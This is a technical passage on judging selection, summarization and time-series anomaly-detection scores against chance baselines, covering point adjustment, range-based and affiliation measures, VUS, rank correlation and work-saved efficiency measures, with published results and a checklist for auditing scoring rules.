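For overlap F1, the formula gives the average random score, so you need repeated runs only to measure how much individual scores vary. On the 100-second recording, random picks of 70 separate seconds have an average F1 of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.03. For scoring rules without a formula, averaging 100 runs reduces the uncertainty in the mean to a tenth of the standard deviation, which is usually enough.

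Random selection scores vary more when the selector picks clips instead of separate seconds. If every five-second clip falls entirely inside or outside an event, the F1 score of 14 random clips has a standard deviation of about 0.07. The careful selector's F1 of 0.85 would be only about two standard deviations above chance, compared with five for separate seconds. A score like this on one short recording is therefore weak evidence of skill when the selector works in clips.

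With n random runs, the smallest p-value an evaluator can report is 1/(n + 1), so a claim of p < 0.001 requires at least 1,000 runs.

### Reporting a score relative to chance

There are several ways to express how far a score is above chance, and the result depends on which null selector is the reference. The table applies three of them to the careful selector's F1 of 0.85.

| Way of reporting | Against random at the same share (0.70) | Against select-all (0.82) |
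|---|---|---|
| Difference in F1 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Ratio × 100 | 121 | 103 |
| Share of the gap between baseline and 1 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

Comparing the selector with random selection shows how well it chooses, given how much it picks, and comparing it with select-all shows whether its choices get a higher F1 than picking everything. A report should include both comparisons, along with the raw score, prevalence and selected share, so that readers can calculate other versions of them.

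Apostolidis, Adamantidou and colleagues (2020), in *Performance over Random*, recommend the ratio for video summarization. They define it as

PoR = S / F × 100

where S is the method's F1 and F is the average F1 of a random summarizer on the same test videos. A score of 100 is chance level.

SumMe and TVSum are small video summarization benchmarks, with 25 and 50 videos. Researchers usually train on a random 80% of the videos, test on the rest and average the results over about five such splits, but different papers use different splits. To address this, Apostolidis and colleagues reran five published methods on the same 50 splits. They also ran a random summarizer 100 times on each split, and scored each human annotator's summaries against those of the other annotators. The F1 scores below are out of 100.

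| Method | SumMe, as published | SumMe, 50 splits | TVSum, as published | TVSum, 50 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dppLSTM | 38.6 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 57.4 |
| VASNet | 49.7 | 43.1 | 61.4 | 59.6 |
| DR-DSN | 41.4 | 41.1 | 57.6 | 56.0 |
| SUM-GAN-sl | 47.3 | 40.9 | 58.0 | 57.2 |
| SUM-GAN-AAE | 48.9 | 41.4 | 58.3 | 56.2 |
| Random | | 40.9 | | 55.1 |
| Human | | 54.8 | | 54.3 |

SUM-GAN-AAE's published score on SumMe is 10 points higher than dppLSTM's, but it scored slightly lower when both were tested on the same 50 splits. Four of the five methods scored within one point of random summaries on SumMe. Dividing each method's average by the random average gives these four a PoR of 100 to 102, compared with about 106 for VASNet. On TVSum, random summaries outscored the human ones, which suggests a problem with the scoring procedure as well as with the methods.

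Some splits were much easier than others. On SumMe, the random summarizer's score had a standard deviation of 5.4 points across splits, far more than the differences between the methods. The trained methods' scores had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with the random summarizer's scores, but only 0.15 to 0.28 with human performance.

Dividing by the random score removed part of this variation. Apostolidis and colleagues simulated 20 comparisons in which each method was tested on different splits, as happens when researchers copy results from other papers. On TVSum, the standard deviation of a method's rank was 0.98 with F1 and 0.57 with PoR. When all methods used the same splits, it was 0.42 with either measure. PoR therefore makes ranks more stable when splits differ, but using the same splits is better.

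PoR is less useful for comparing datasets with different prevalences. Measured against select-all, a perfect selector has a ratio of 121 when π = 0.7 and 1,050 when π = 0.05, so a ratio of 120 is nearly perfect in the first case and poor in the second.

Using the share of the remaining gap avoids this because a perfect score is always 1. Van de Bijl and colleagues (2024) suggest this kind of rescaling for any measure. Their Dutch Scaler instead calculates what mixture of the best blind classifier and an ideal one would produce the observed score.

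For the careful selector, the mixture is 82% select-all and 18% perfect selection. This is the same as taking all 70 event seconds and dropping 18% of the 30 quiet ones. A selector that picks almost 95 seconds can therefore get the same F1 of 0.85 as one that picks 70.

The Dutch Scaler also lets the ideal classifier make errors, which is useful when people disagree about the ground truth. On VideoXum, where human summaries score 0.338, measuring progress toward an F1 of 1 would make every method look almost equally bad.

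### Measures that give blind selection no credit

Evaluators can also replace or supplement F1 with measures whose chance level is zero. These measures all depend on true negatives or prevalence, which F1 leaves out.

Informedness is recall minus the false positive rate, which is the share of quiet material that the selector picks. Select-all has a recall of 1 and a false positive rate of 1, so its informedness is zero. A random selection of any size also gets zero on average.

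Cohen's kappa starts with the share of the recording on which selection and ground truth agree, and subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is πq + (1 − π)(1 − q).

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between the two markings when each second counts as 1 or 0:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

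For select-all this is 0/0, so code usually needs a rule that sets it to zero.

Precision-recall-gain rescales precision and recall so that a value equal to the prevalence becomes 0 and a perfect value stays at 1. The precision gain is (P − π) / ((1 − π)P), where P is precision and π is the prevalence, and the recall gain has the same form. The F1 gain is their arithmetic mean. Select-all has a precision gain of 0 but a recall gain of 1, so its F1 gain is 0.5 at every prevalence. This constant score makes select-all easy to recognize but still gives it some credit.

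The table compares four selections from the 100-second recording.

| Selection | F1 | Informedness | Kappa | MCC | F1 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 seconds, 59.5 right | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 49 seconds, all right | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Everything | 0.82 | 0 | 0 | 0 by convention | 0.50 |
| 10 seconds, 5 right | 0.13 | −0.10 | −0.06 | −0.15 | −15.3 |

F1 gain, like F1, gives 49 correct seconds the same score as the entire recording. The other three measures separate them clearly. They also give the ten-second selection a negative score, because picking seconds at random would have been right 70% of the time. F1 gain has no lower limit, so one bad recording can dominate an average.

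Each measure's drawbacks are easiest to see when events are rare. Suppose a selector finds 90% of the event time and wrongly picks 5% of the quiet time.

| Prevalence | Precision | F1 | Informedness | Kappa | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Informedness stays the same, so it is suitable for comparing detection skill across datasets. But relying on it for rare events could leave someone with a selector that is wrong in 85% of its picks. Kappa and MCC fall because they take the false alarms into account, but users then can't tell whether a lower score on a new dataset reflects a worse selector or rarer events. MCC is also hard to convert into time or money.

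The choice of metric matters less when all selectors pick the same amount. Van de Bijl and colleagues show that F1, informedness, kappa and MCC all increase linearly with the number of true positives in that case. On a single recording, they therefore rank the selectors in the same order.

None of these measures shows how much work a selector saves. Selecting a random 10% of the recording and selecting all of it both have an expected informedness of zero, but the whole recording takes ten times as long to annotate.

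## Checking what the scoring rule counts as a hit

The chance curve for overlap F1 assumes that one picked second earns at most one second of credit. Some scoring rules give more, either by crediting a whole event for a single hit or by giving partial credit to nearby picks. Under such a rule, a selector that picks a random 1% of the material can score above 0.9. An efficiency measure won't reveal the problem, because selecting only 1% looks efficient. Evaluators can find it by running blind selections through the same scoring code.

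### Point adjustment

The best-known generous rule is point adjustment, the whole-event credit described in the first section. Flagging one point in an event earns credit for the entire event, while false alarms count only as the points actually flagged. Anomaly detection researchers adopted the rule, reasoning that one alert during a fault is enough for an operator to act.

To find the chance level, suppose a selector flags each point at random with probability q. It misses an event of L points only if it leaves all L of them unflagged, which happens with probability (1 − q)^L. With prevalence π, this gives

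- R = 1 − (1 − q)^L
- P = πR / (πR + q(1 − π))
- F1 = 2πR / (πR + q(1 − π) + π)

In a recording of 100,000 points with ten events of 500 points each (π = 0.05), a selector that flags 1% of points at random flags about 1,000, of which about 50 lie inside events. Its chance of missing a given event is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so point adjustment raises the number of correct points from 50 to about 4,970 and leaves the 950 false positives unchanged. Precision rises from 0.05 to 0.84, recall from 0.01 to 0.99, and F1 from 0.017 to 0.91.

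| Share flagged at random | F1 without adjustment | F1 with adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.56 |
| 0.7% | 0.012 | 0.92 |
| 1% | 0.017 | 0.91 |
| 10% | 0.067 | 0.51 |
| 100% | 0.095 | 0.095 |

Under overlap F1, the best blind strategy is to select everything. With point adjustment, selecting everything scores only 0.095 here, and the best blind strategy is to flag about 0.7% of the points. An evaluator who checked only the select-everything strategy would wrongly conclude that point adjustment was safe.

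Reporting time efficiency beside the score wouldn't help either. The selector that flags 1% of the recording skips the other 99%, so both numbers look excellent even though 95% of its flags are false alarms. In the PREFAB study, time efficiency revealed the problem with uniform sampling because uniform sampling picked nearly everything. Here the evaluator needs to compare the selector with a random selection of the same size.

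Random flagging scores higher when events are longer. At 5% prevalence, its highest expected F1 is 0.37 when events last 10 points, 0.77 at 100 points and 0.99 at 5,000.

### Random scores against published detectors

Kim, Choi and colleagues tested this on real benchmarks in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021). By then point adjustment was a standard step, and some researchers reported only the adjusted F1. The paper appeared at AAAI in 2022 and prompted much of the later work on replacements.

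Kim and colleagues used five datasets. SWaT and WADI come from scaled-down water treatment and water distribution plants that researchers had attacked. SMD contains readings from 28 servers, and MSL and SMAP come from NASA spacecraft. They compared seven published neural-network detectors with a baseline that gave every point a random score, averaging the baseline's results over five runs. They also tried a detector with no learning, which used the size of the recent sensor readings as its anomaly score. For every method, they chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on the test data.

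| Dataset | Prevalence | Adjusted: random | Adjusted: best published | Plain: random | Plain: best published | Plain: raw readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 12.3% | 0.969 | 0.935 | 0.216 | 0.810 | 0.781 |
| WADI | 5.8% | 0.965 | 0.855 | 0.109 | 0.570 | 0.353 |
| MSL | 10.5% | 0.931 | 0.927 | 0.190 | 0.217 | 0.239 |
| SMAP | 12.8% | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.227 | 0.333 | 0.229 |
| SMD | 4.2% | 0.804 | 0.944 | 0.080 | 0.529 | 0.494 |

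With adjustment, the random score beat every published detector on four of the five datasets. SMD was the exception because its events are short, averaging about 90 points versus hundreds or thousands elsewhere. For events of that length at SMD's prevalence, the formula gives a best blind score of about 0.73. The measured score of 0.804 is higher, probably because real events vary in length and the longest ones, which random flags almost always hit, contribute the most points.

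All five of the random detector's plain F1 scores are within 0.004 of 2π/(1 + π), the score for selecting everything, because the best threshold for a random score is one that flags every point. On MSL, the seven published detectors had plain F1 scores between 0.190 and 0.217, so none did much better than selecting everything. Their adjusted scores on the same data went as high as 0.927.

Kim and colleagues also found that most detectors failed to beat the raw sensor readings on plain F1. They write that one detector, GDN, beat the untrained baselines on every dataset, but in their results it scored slightly lower on MSL, at 0.217 against 0.239.

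A random score does badly under point adjustment if its threshold is too low. *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay function* (Gim and Min, 2023) reports an adjusted F1 of 0.453 for a random score on SWaT. The formula gives this value for a selector that flags about a third of the points. An evaluator who tests a random score at only one threshold could therefore miss the fault.

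The formula for recall in the main text of Kim and colleagues contains a mistake. For a single event it reads

R = 1 − (1/γ) × δ^L

where γ is the prevalence and δ is the threshold, so that δ = 1 − q. The factor 1/γ should not be there. Recall is a probability given that a point lies in an event, so the derivation has to divide by γ. But the probability it divides, that a point lies in an event and the selector missed that event, already contains a factor of γ, and the two cancel. The correct recall is 1 − δ^L.

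The general formula in the paper's appendix reduces to this when there is one event, and Gim and Min derive the same result. In the example above, the printed formula gives a recall of 0.87 instead of 0.99 when the selector flags 1% of the points. When the selector flags 0.1%, the printed formula gives a recall of −11, which is impossible. The mistake understates random scores, so correcting it strengthens the paper's argument. The experiments don't depend on the printed formula.

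Point adjustment is still in use. *Detecting the Undetectable* (July 2026), a paper on a new detector, reports the adjusted F1 alongside plain F1 and one of the replacements below.

### Requiring more than one hit

Kim and colleagues proposed a stricter version of point adjustment called PA%K. It credits a whole event only if the detector flagged more than K% of the event's points. At K = 0 this is ordinary point adjustment, and at K = 100 it is plain F1. To avoid choosing K, evaluators can compute F1 for every value from 0 to 100 and take the area under the curve. On SWaT, this area was 0.88 for a trained network and 0.41 for a random score.

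PA%K prevents a high score from flagging 1% of points at random, because such a selector would almost never hit 20% of a long event. But random flagging works again once the selected share is slightly above K. In the 500-point example with K = 20, flagging 23% at random gets credit for about 94% of the events and an F1 of about 0.30. With K = 5, flagging 7% at random scores about 0.58. Without the adjustment, the same selections would score about 0.08 and 0.06. Random selection still benefits from the rule, but it has to flag more points and produces more false alarms.

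The stricter rule also has a drawback for users who need only one alert. Gim and Min describe a detector that flags only the first moment of an event. Its F1 is 0.933 with point adjustment but 0.222 under PA%K with K = 20, the same as its plain F1. A detector that flags more of the event, but much later, gets 0.933 under both rules, even though an operator would prefer the early alert.

Their solution is to credit the whole event after one hit but reduce the credit the longer the detector takes. This rewards early detection, but it doesn't solve the problem of random scores. In their own results for SMAP and SWaT, the random score beat all three trained detectors at both decay rates they tried. On SWaT with the faster decay, the random score got 0.371, compared with 0.287 for the best trained detector. In a long event, the first random flag usually lands near the beginning, so the delay reduces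 the credit only slightly.

### Scoring events as ranges

The range-based measure of Tatbul and colleagues gives each event equal weight and, by default, rewards the share of the event that the detector covers, so random flags gain little. It has a different weakness in how it averages precision, because it scores each unbroken flagged stretch separately and weights them all equally, regardless of length.

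Huet, Navarro and Rossi (2022), in *Local Evaluation of Time Series Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, built a selector that exploits this:

1. Find one event that is easy to detect, for example because the temperature drops below a fixed value.
2. Inside that event, flag every other point. This creates many tiny stretches, each with perfect precision.
3. Flag everything outside the event.

If the easy event breaks into k pieces, precision is at least k/(k + 2), because only the two long stretches on either side are false positives. Recall is about 1 − 1/(2n) for n events, because the selector covers half of the easy event and all of every other event. Both approach 1 as k and n grow, even though the selector has flagged almost the whole recording.

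Tatbul and colleagues allow a penalty when several stretches cover one event. The penalty would reduce recall only for the easy event, so the trick would still work on a recording with many events.

This selector has to find one event, but it needs no information about the others. Random flagging would not have revealed this weakness, so testing a scoring rule with null selectors is not enough to show that the rule is sound. An efficiency measure would help here because the selector saves almost no work.

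### Giving credit for being close

Huet and colleagues proposed a replacement called the affiliation measure, which gives credit for near misses. An alarm raised just before an event is useful, but overlap F1 counts it as wrong.

The measure divides the recording into zones, one per event, so that every moment belongs to its nearest event. For each flagged moment, it calculates the probability that a random moment in the same zone lies at least as far from the event. This probability is 1 inside the event and falls to 0 at the far edge of the zone. Precision is the average of these probabilities over the flagged moments. Recall is based on the distance from each moment of the event to the nearest flagged moment. The measure then averages precision and recall over events.

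A selector that flags everything has a recall of 1. Its precision follows from the share p of the zone that the event fills. Flags inside the event make up a share p and get a value of 1. The remaining share, 1 − p, gets values spread evenly between 0 and 1 − p, with an average of (1 − p)/2. Together this is

p + (1 − p)²/2 = 1/2 + p²/2

For rare events, precision is therefore about 0.5 and F1 about 0.67. Huet and colleagues state that a precision near 0.5 means the detector did no better than chance. Readers who see only the F1 may not realize that 0.67 is also chance level.

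The table compares the selector that exploits range-based F1 with the best of three real detectors on each dataset.

| Dataset | Range-based F1: exploit | Range-based F1: best detector | Affiliation F1: exploit | Affiliation F1: best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine temperature | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| New York taxi trips | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Tweets about Apple | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
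| SWaT | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

The exploit scores close to chance on the affiliation measure everywhere. On the taxi data, none of the three detectors located the events better than chance, with precision between 0.38 and 0.51.

### Averaging over thresholds and tolerances

The measures so far need a fixed set of flags, so the result depends on where the evaluator sets the detector's threshold. Boniol, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *VUS*, avoid this by scoring the detector at every threshold. VUS stands for "volume under the surface", and it builds on two older measures:

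- **AUC-ROC** is the area under the curve of recall against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that a random event point has a higher anomaly score than a random quiet point, so its chance level is 0.5.
- **AUC-PR** is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Its chance level is the prevalence.

VUS adds a buffer on both sides of each event. A flag at the event's edge gets full credit, and the credit falls to about 0.71 at the far end of the buffer. The evaluator computes the area under the ROC curve (VUS-ROC) or the precision-recall curve (VUS-PR) for every buffer length from zero to a maximum and averages the results. Boniol and colleagues compared 13 measures on 900 recordings and found these two the most reliable when labels were noisy or slightly out of place.

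The buffer raises the chance level because widening every event increases the prevalence. Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, measured this on a benchmark of 870 recordings. A random score had an average VUS-PR of 0.03 without a buffer and 0.16 with buffers of up to 128 points.

Their alternative, AutoVUS, chooses a separate buffer for each event and detector, and widens it only if the detector gains more from it than a random score would. It reports the result as a share of the gap between chance and a perfect score. The random score gets 0.04 rather than zero because AutoVUS chooses the buffer after seeing the scores, so chance can still raise the result slightly.

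In an example chosen by AutoVUS's designers, a detector with broad, badly placed alarms scores 0.689 on VUS-PR and a precise one scores 0.608. AutoVUS reverses the order, scoring them 0.261 and 0.605. Because the designers chose the example themselves, it is better evidence that VUS-PR has this problem than that AutoVUS solves it.

Sylligardos and colleagues also made VUS about 76 times faster to compute, which helps anyone who wants to run null selectors. Scoring 32 detectors on the benchmark used to take 7 hours and 38 minutes. At that speed, scoring 100 random runs would take about a day, but with the faster version it should take around 20 minutes.

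VUS needs an anomaly score for every point, so it can't evaluate a selector that only returns a list of clips. It also doesn't measure how much a user would have to review, since it averages over thresholds that nobody would use.

None of the replacements suits every purpose. In *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025) tested 37 measures that score flags directly, checking each against nine formal requirements. For example, detecting an additional event must raise the score, and a second alarm for the same event must lower it. None met all nine, so they designed two that do. Their requirements assume that the labels are correct and that every alarm takes some effort to handle. These assumptions fit a control room, but someone recovering the full extent of each event may not care whether the selection is in one piece or two.

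### How much luck can add

Most of the evidence that these replacements resist random scores came from the researchers who proposed them. Yang and colleagues treat this resistance as a separate property in their taxonomy, but they assign it mainly based on how a measure is designed. Lyu's *Did We Actually Fix It?* (July 2026) tested it directly.

Lyu applied 12 measures, including point adjustment as a control, to the 250 recordings of the UCR Anomaly Archive. Each recording has a single event, which typically fills only 0.34% of it. For every recording, Lyu generated 41 anomaly scores that contained no information about the event:

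- 10 of random noise
- 10 random walks, which drift up and down smoothly
- 10 with a single spike in a random place
- 10 with regularly spaced spikes
- 1 that was constant

Lyu used six real detectors for comparison and counted the recordings on which a score without skill reached at least 90% of the best detector's result, first with one try and then with the best of several.

| Measure | One try | Best of 10 | Best of 41 | Typical result of one random try |
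|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% | 0.68 |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% | 0.60 |
| AUC-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% | 0.50 |
| PA%K, K = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% | 0.02 |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% | 0.009 |
| Range-based F1 | 1% | 3% | 6% | 0.009 |

With one try, the replacements for point adjustment all worked as intended. With the best of 41 tries, affiliation F1 did worse than point adjustment itself, which reached about 76%. VUS-ROC and VUS-PR come from the same researchers and software, but on 131 recordings luck was enough for VUS-ROC and not for VUS-PR, while the reverse never happened.

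A simple model explains the result for affiliation. If a selector flags one random moment and the event is very short, precision and recall are both close to the probability that another random moment would be farther from the event. That probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so one try in ten scores above 0.9. The chance that at least one of N tries scores above 0.9 is 1 − 0.9^N, which is 65% for 10 tries and 99% for 41. Not all of Lyu's scores came from single flags, so the match with Lyu's 60% and 98% is partly a coincidence, but the mechanism is probably the same.

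AUC-ROC rises for a similar reason. A random walk changes slowly, so all the event's points have similar scores. If the walk happens to be near its peak during the event, those points score higher than almost all the others. One walk in ten should have an AUC-ROC above 0.9, so the chance that at least one of ten walks does is 65%, close to the 60% that Lyu observed. With random noise, by contrast, AUC-ROC stays near 0.5, with a standard deviation of only 0.03 for about 100 event points.

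This kind of luck does little to raise AUC-PR. If the event scores higher than 90% of the recording, the 10% above it is still about 30 times as long as the event, so precision stays around 3%. The best real detector typically had a VUS-PR of 0.47, and a random score could reach 90% of that only if no more than about 0.2% of the recording scored higher than the event. Most of the recordings on which a random score did succeed were ones the real detectors had handled badly.

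Lyu's test picks the best try separately for each recording, which makes it harsher than the usual way of choosing the best random seed. A researcher who reports the best of 41 runs normally picks one run for the whole benchmark, so good and bad luck average out across recordings. If the AUC-ROC of random walks were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 41 runs would average only about 0.54 over 250 recordings, but about 0.78 over five. The risk of a score inflated by luck is therefore greatest in small evaluations and when researchers choose settings separately for each recording.

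The results also varied between datasets. On SMD, the real detectors were strong enough that no random score came close on VUS-ROC, even with 41 tries. On NAB, where the test used 52 recordings, VUS-PR reached 25% and range-based F1 reached 35%. Lyu recommends VUS-PR or another measure based on precision and recall, and asks researchers to report how many attempts they made. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Liu and Paparrizos had already named biased measures among the field's main problems, and their benchmark uses VUS-PR as its main measure.

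The low figure for range-based F1 suggests that the measure resists luck, but a deliberate strategy can still exploit it. The exploit by Huet and colleagues works by breaking up one easy event, and Lyu's 41 scores could not include this strategy because they were all blind.

### When the pipeline makes most of the choices

A scoring procedure that uses ordinary overlap F1 can also reward blind selectors if other steps in the evaluation determine most of the selection. Otani, Nakashima and colleagues (2019) found such a case in the benchmarks SumMe and TVSum in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Video Summaries*.

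Most of the methods they examined make a summary in three steps. A model gives every frame an importance score. An algorithm divides the video into segments, usually where the picture changes. Finally, a knapsack solver chooses the set of segments with the highest total importance that fits within 15% of the video's length. Researchers had concentrated on the first step.

Otani and colleagues replaced the importance scores with random numbers and kept the other steps the same. On TVSum, the resulting summaries had an average F1 of 0.57. Human summaries scored against those of other annotators got 0.54, and recent published methods got 0.58 to 0.64. On SumMe, random scores got 0.41 when each summary's F1 was taken from its best match among the human references. Published methods that used the same segmentation got 0.41 to 0.45, and humans got 0.54.

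This happens because most researchers set a segment's value to the average importance of its frames, so a long segment is worth no more than a short one but takes up more of the 15%. The solver therefore fills the summary with short segments, whatever the importance scores are. On TVSum, the evaluation code builds the human reference summaries from annotators' scores with the same segments and solver, so the references also consist of short segments.

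In one test, Otani and colleagues cut the video into segments at random, ignoring its content. Half the segments had about 30 frames and half about 90, so the short segments made up about a quarter of the video. If two summaries each fill 15% of the video from that quarter at random, they share 15/25 = 60% of their frames, for an F1 of 0.60. The measured F1 was 0.58. Without the preference for short segments, two random summaries would share only 15% of their frames.

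Two changes reduced the effect. When all segments had about the same length, better importance scores led to better F1 scores. When the solver used the sum of the frame scores instead of the average, human summaries clearly outperformed random ones. Otani and colleagues note that most researchers used the average because it gives much higher F1 scores on TVSum.

They also asked people to compare summaries from one published method with summaries made from random importance scores, using the same segmentation for both. The random summaries did slightly better, and 46% of the answers rated the two equally good or bad. The similar F1 scores on SumMe therefore correctly reflected that the published method's summaries were no better, but it would be a mistake to credit its importance model for its score.

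Otani and colleagues recommend skipping the last two steps and using rank correlation to compare the importance scores directly with human scores. On TVSum, Kendall's τ was 0.000 for random scores, 0.020 and 0.042 for two published methods, and 0.177 for humans. The comparison separates the methods from chance and shows how far they were from the level of agreement among humans. But it works only for methods that score every frame, and it doesn't evaluate the summary a viewer would see.

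Later researchers have mostly kept F1 and added baselines, as Apostolidis et al. and Goulas et al. did (see the previous section). The underlying effect remains, and it probably explains why constant scores got a high F1 on the newer benchmark Mr. HiSum.

### Auditing a scoring rule

An evaluator can check a rule for these problems before using it to compare selectors:

1. **Trace a single hit.** Score a selection with one correct point, then add one false point. Compare how much credit the first earns with how much the second costs. Under point adjustment, one correct point can earn 500 points of credit.
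2. **Run random selections of many sizes.** Try selected shares from 0.1% to 100% and plot the score. The peak may be at a very small share, as with point adjustment, or at 100%, as with overlap F1.
3. **Vary the form of the blind selection.** Use single points, long clips, regular spacing and smooth random walks. Repeat the test on recordings with short events and with long ones.
4. **Try to cheat.** Assume the selector knows where one easy event is. Break the selection into tiny pieces around that event, merge it into long stretches elsewhere, and see whether the score rises.
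5. **Replace one step at a time.** If the evaluation includes segmentation, a budget or a solver, keep those steps and feed them random or constant scores. The result shows how much of the final score they produce without the model.
6. **Count the attempts.** Decide in advance how many seeds and settings each method gets, report the average over seeds, and give the blind selectors the same number of tries.
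7. **Compare the real selectors with the best blind result.** If they are close, change the rule or report a stricter measure beside it, and publish the blind scores in either case.

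## Choosing an efficiency measure to report beside coverage

A sound scoring rule measures how well a selection matches the events, but anyone deciding whether to use the selector also needs to know how much work it saves. Researchers in medical literature screening and earthquake forecasting have dealt with this problem for years and arrived at essentially the same measure, the share of events found minus the share of material selected. It is zero for a selector that takes everything and, on average, for one that picks at random.

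### Choosing the unit

The best unit measures whatever is in short supply, such as a person's time, computing power or attention. Seconds of recording are a good unit when reviewing a clip takes as long as playing it. In the PREFAB study, this was true only without previews, because previews doubled the viewing time.

An experienced reviewer needs between 30 seconds and several minutes to judge a citation, according to *Using text mining for study identification in systematic reviews*. Researchers therefore have to assume an average time to convert document counts into hours, and their assumptions differ. *The semi-automation of title and abstract screening* estimates that skipping 24,112 records would save 201 hours, or 30 seconds per record. *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening* assumes one minute and $1.50 per abstract. In its largest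 example, a second reviewer could skip 4,953 of 9,648 abstracts, saving about 83 hours and $7,500. At 30 seconds per abstract, the same reviewer would save about 41 hours.

That example also shows why the team's total reading matters. The second reviewer skips about half of the abstracts, but if the first reviewer still reads all of them, the team saves only about a quarter of its reading.

For alarms, the number of interruptions is usually a more useful measure than their total duration. A detector that is on for 1% of the day could raise one alarm lasting 14 minutes or 29 alarms lasting 30 seconds each. The selected share is the same in both cases, but staff have to stop and look 29 times in the second. Counting false alarms per hour or per day captures this difference.

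### Counting what the selector examined

Time efficiency (TE) counts only the material that the selector passes on. The selector may have examined far more to choose it, and whoever pays for the computing needs to know how much.

Lu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *TESS*, measure this for systems that choose video frames to help a model answer a question. Their sampled-frame ratio (SFR) is

SFR = 100 × (distinct frames encoded or scored) / (all frames in the source videos)

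Both counts are totals over all the test questions. Each frame the selector scores counts once per question, even if the selector scores it again or rejects it. The table gives results on LongVideoBench, a benchmark of questions about long videos. GPU hours cover the whole process, including answering the questions.

| Method | SFR | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| AKS | 3.7% | 8.6 |
| QCA | 3.7% | 7.8 |
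| Q-Frame | 3.7% | 6.4 |
| FOCUS | 1.6% | 5.2 |
| TESS | 1.5% | 3.4 |

All five methods pass 64 frames to the model, so a measure based on output alone would rate them as equally efficient. SFR separates them into two groups but doesn't capture differences within each group, because it counts frames and some methods do more work per frame. AKS takes about a third more GPU time than Q-Frame at the same SFR, and FOCUS takes about 50% more than TESS at nearly the same SFR.

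SFR also depends on how many candidate frames each method's developers chose to sample. When Lu and colleagues gave four methods the same candidates and the same image encoder, TESS took the longest to select frames, at 0.41 seconds per question. QCA took 0.38 seconds, FOCUS 0.34, and simply picking the best-matching frames 0.18. TESS's greater overall efficiency therefore probably comes from using fewer candidates and a different encoder.

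Sampling fewer candidate frames can miss evidence, because a selector can't choose a frame it never examined. In a subset of questions with marked evidence, the candidate frames contained 96.4% of the evidence needed, and TESS's final 64 frames contained 79.1%. Most of the loss therefore came from selection, not candidate sampling.

In literature screening, people often have to label documents before the selector can learn from them. *Improving Active Learning in Systematic Reviews* (2018) includes these documents in its measure of work, called burden. Suppose reviewers label 300 of 2,000 documents, and the system then marks 500 of the rest as relevant for them to read. The burden is (300 + 500)/2,000 = 0.40. Without the 300 documents labeled for training, it would be 0.25.

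### Rewarding savings or closeness to a target

TE rewards any saving, so selecting nothing gives a perfect TE of 1. ΔTE instead rewards closeness to the ground truth's TE.

A target makes sense when the amount itself matters, as when a benchmark asks for one-minute summaries. But a time budget is usually a maximum, and finishing early does no harm. In that case, a one-sided measure is better:

excess = max(0, q − limit)

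On the 100-second recording from the first section, with a limit of 0.70, a selector that picks 49 seconds and one that picks 70 both have an excess of zero. Selecting everything has an excess of 0.30. Unlike ΔTE, this measure does not penalize a selector for saving more time than the ground truth would.

ΔTE also doesn't show the direction of an error, because it uses absolute values. Moon and colleagues explain that their regression baseline reacted to small changes in its input and marked too many turning points, especially when arousal was flat. Its ΔTE of 0.197 could also have come from marking too few. Reporting the average TE of both the method and the ground truth would show which way the method tends to err.

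Another problem with taking the target from the ground truth is that it then depends on how the researchers defined an event. If Moon and colleagues had used three-second clips instead of five-second ones, the ground truth would have left out more of each session, and the target would have changed even though the players' needs had not.

### Work saved over sampling

Medical researchers write systematic reviews to summarize all the studies on a question. Their searches often return thousands of titles and abstracts, most of them irrelevant. In *Reducing workload in systematic review preparation using automated citation classification* (2006), Cohen and colleagues trained a classifier to screen some of these out and measured its value as work saved over sampling (WSS).

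The measure fixes a required recall r, usually 95%, and finds how much reviewers can leave unread once they reach it:

WSS@r = (TN + FN)/N − (1 − r)

Here N is the number of documents, and TN + FN is the number left unread, including relevant ones that the classifier missed. The formula subtracts 1 − r because a reviewer could read a random 95% of the documents, find 95% of the relevant ones on average, and save 5% of the work without a classifier.

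Suppose a search returns 2,000 documents, of which 200 are relevant. A classifier selects 800 documents, including 190 (95%) of the relevant ones. Reviewers skip the other 1,200, or 60% of the total, so WSS@95 is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55.

Cohen and colleagues tested 15 drug topics and found savings on 11, including at least 50% on three. WSS has since become the standard measure in the field, but researchers calculate it in two ways. *Improving Active Learning in Systematic Reviews* reports 1 − burden, without subtracting the 5%. *Bag of concepts can enhance other text representations* (2026) uses 1 − burden − (1 − yield), where yield means recall. The first formula can therefore give a score 0.05 higher for the same result.

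WSS also has a maximum that depends on prevalence. A perfect classifier selects only relevant documents, so its WSS is r(1 − π). At 95% recall, this is 0.90 when 5% of the documents are relevant and 0.475 when half are. *Automation of Citation Screening for Systematic Literature Reviews using Neural Networks* (2022) gives 0.45 for the second case, apparently because it doesn't count the relevant documents missed at 95% recall as work saved.

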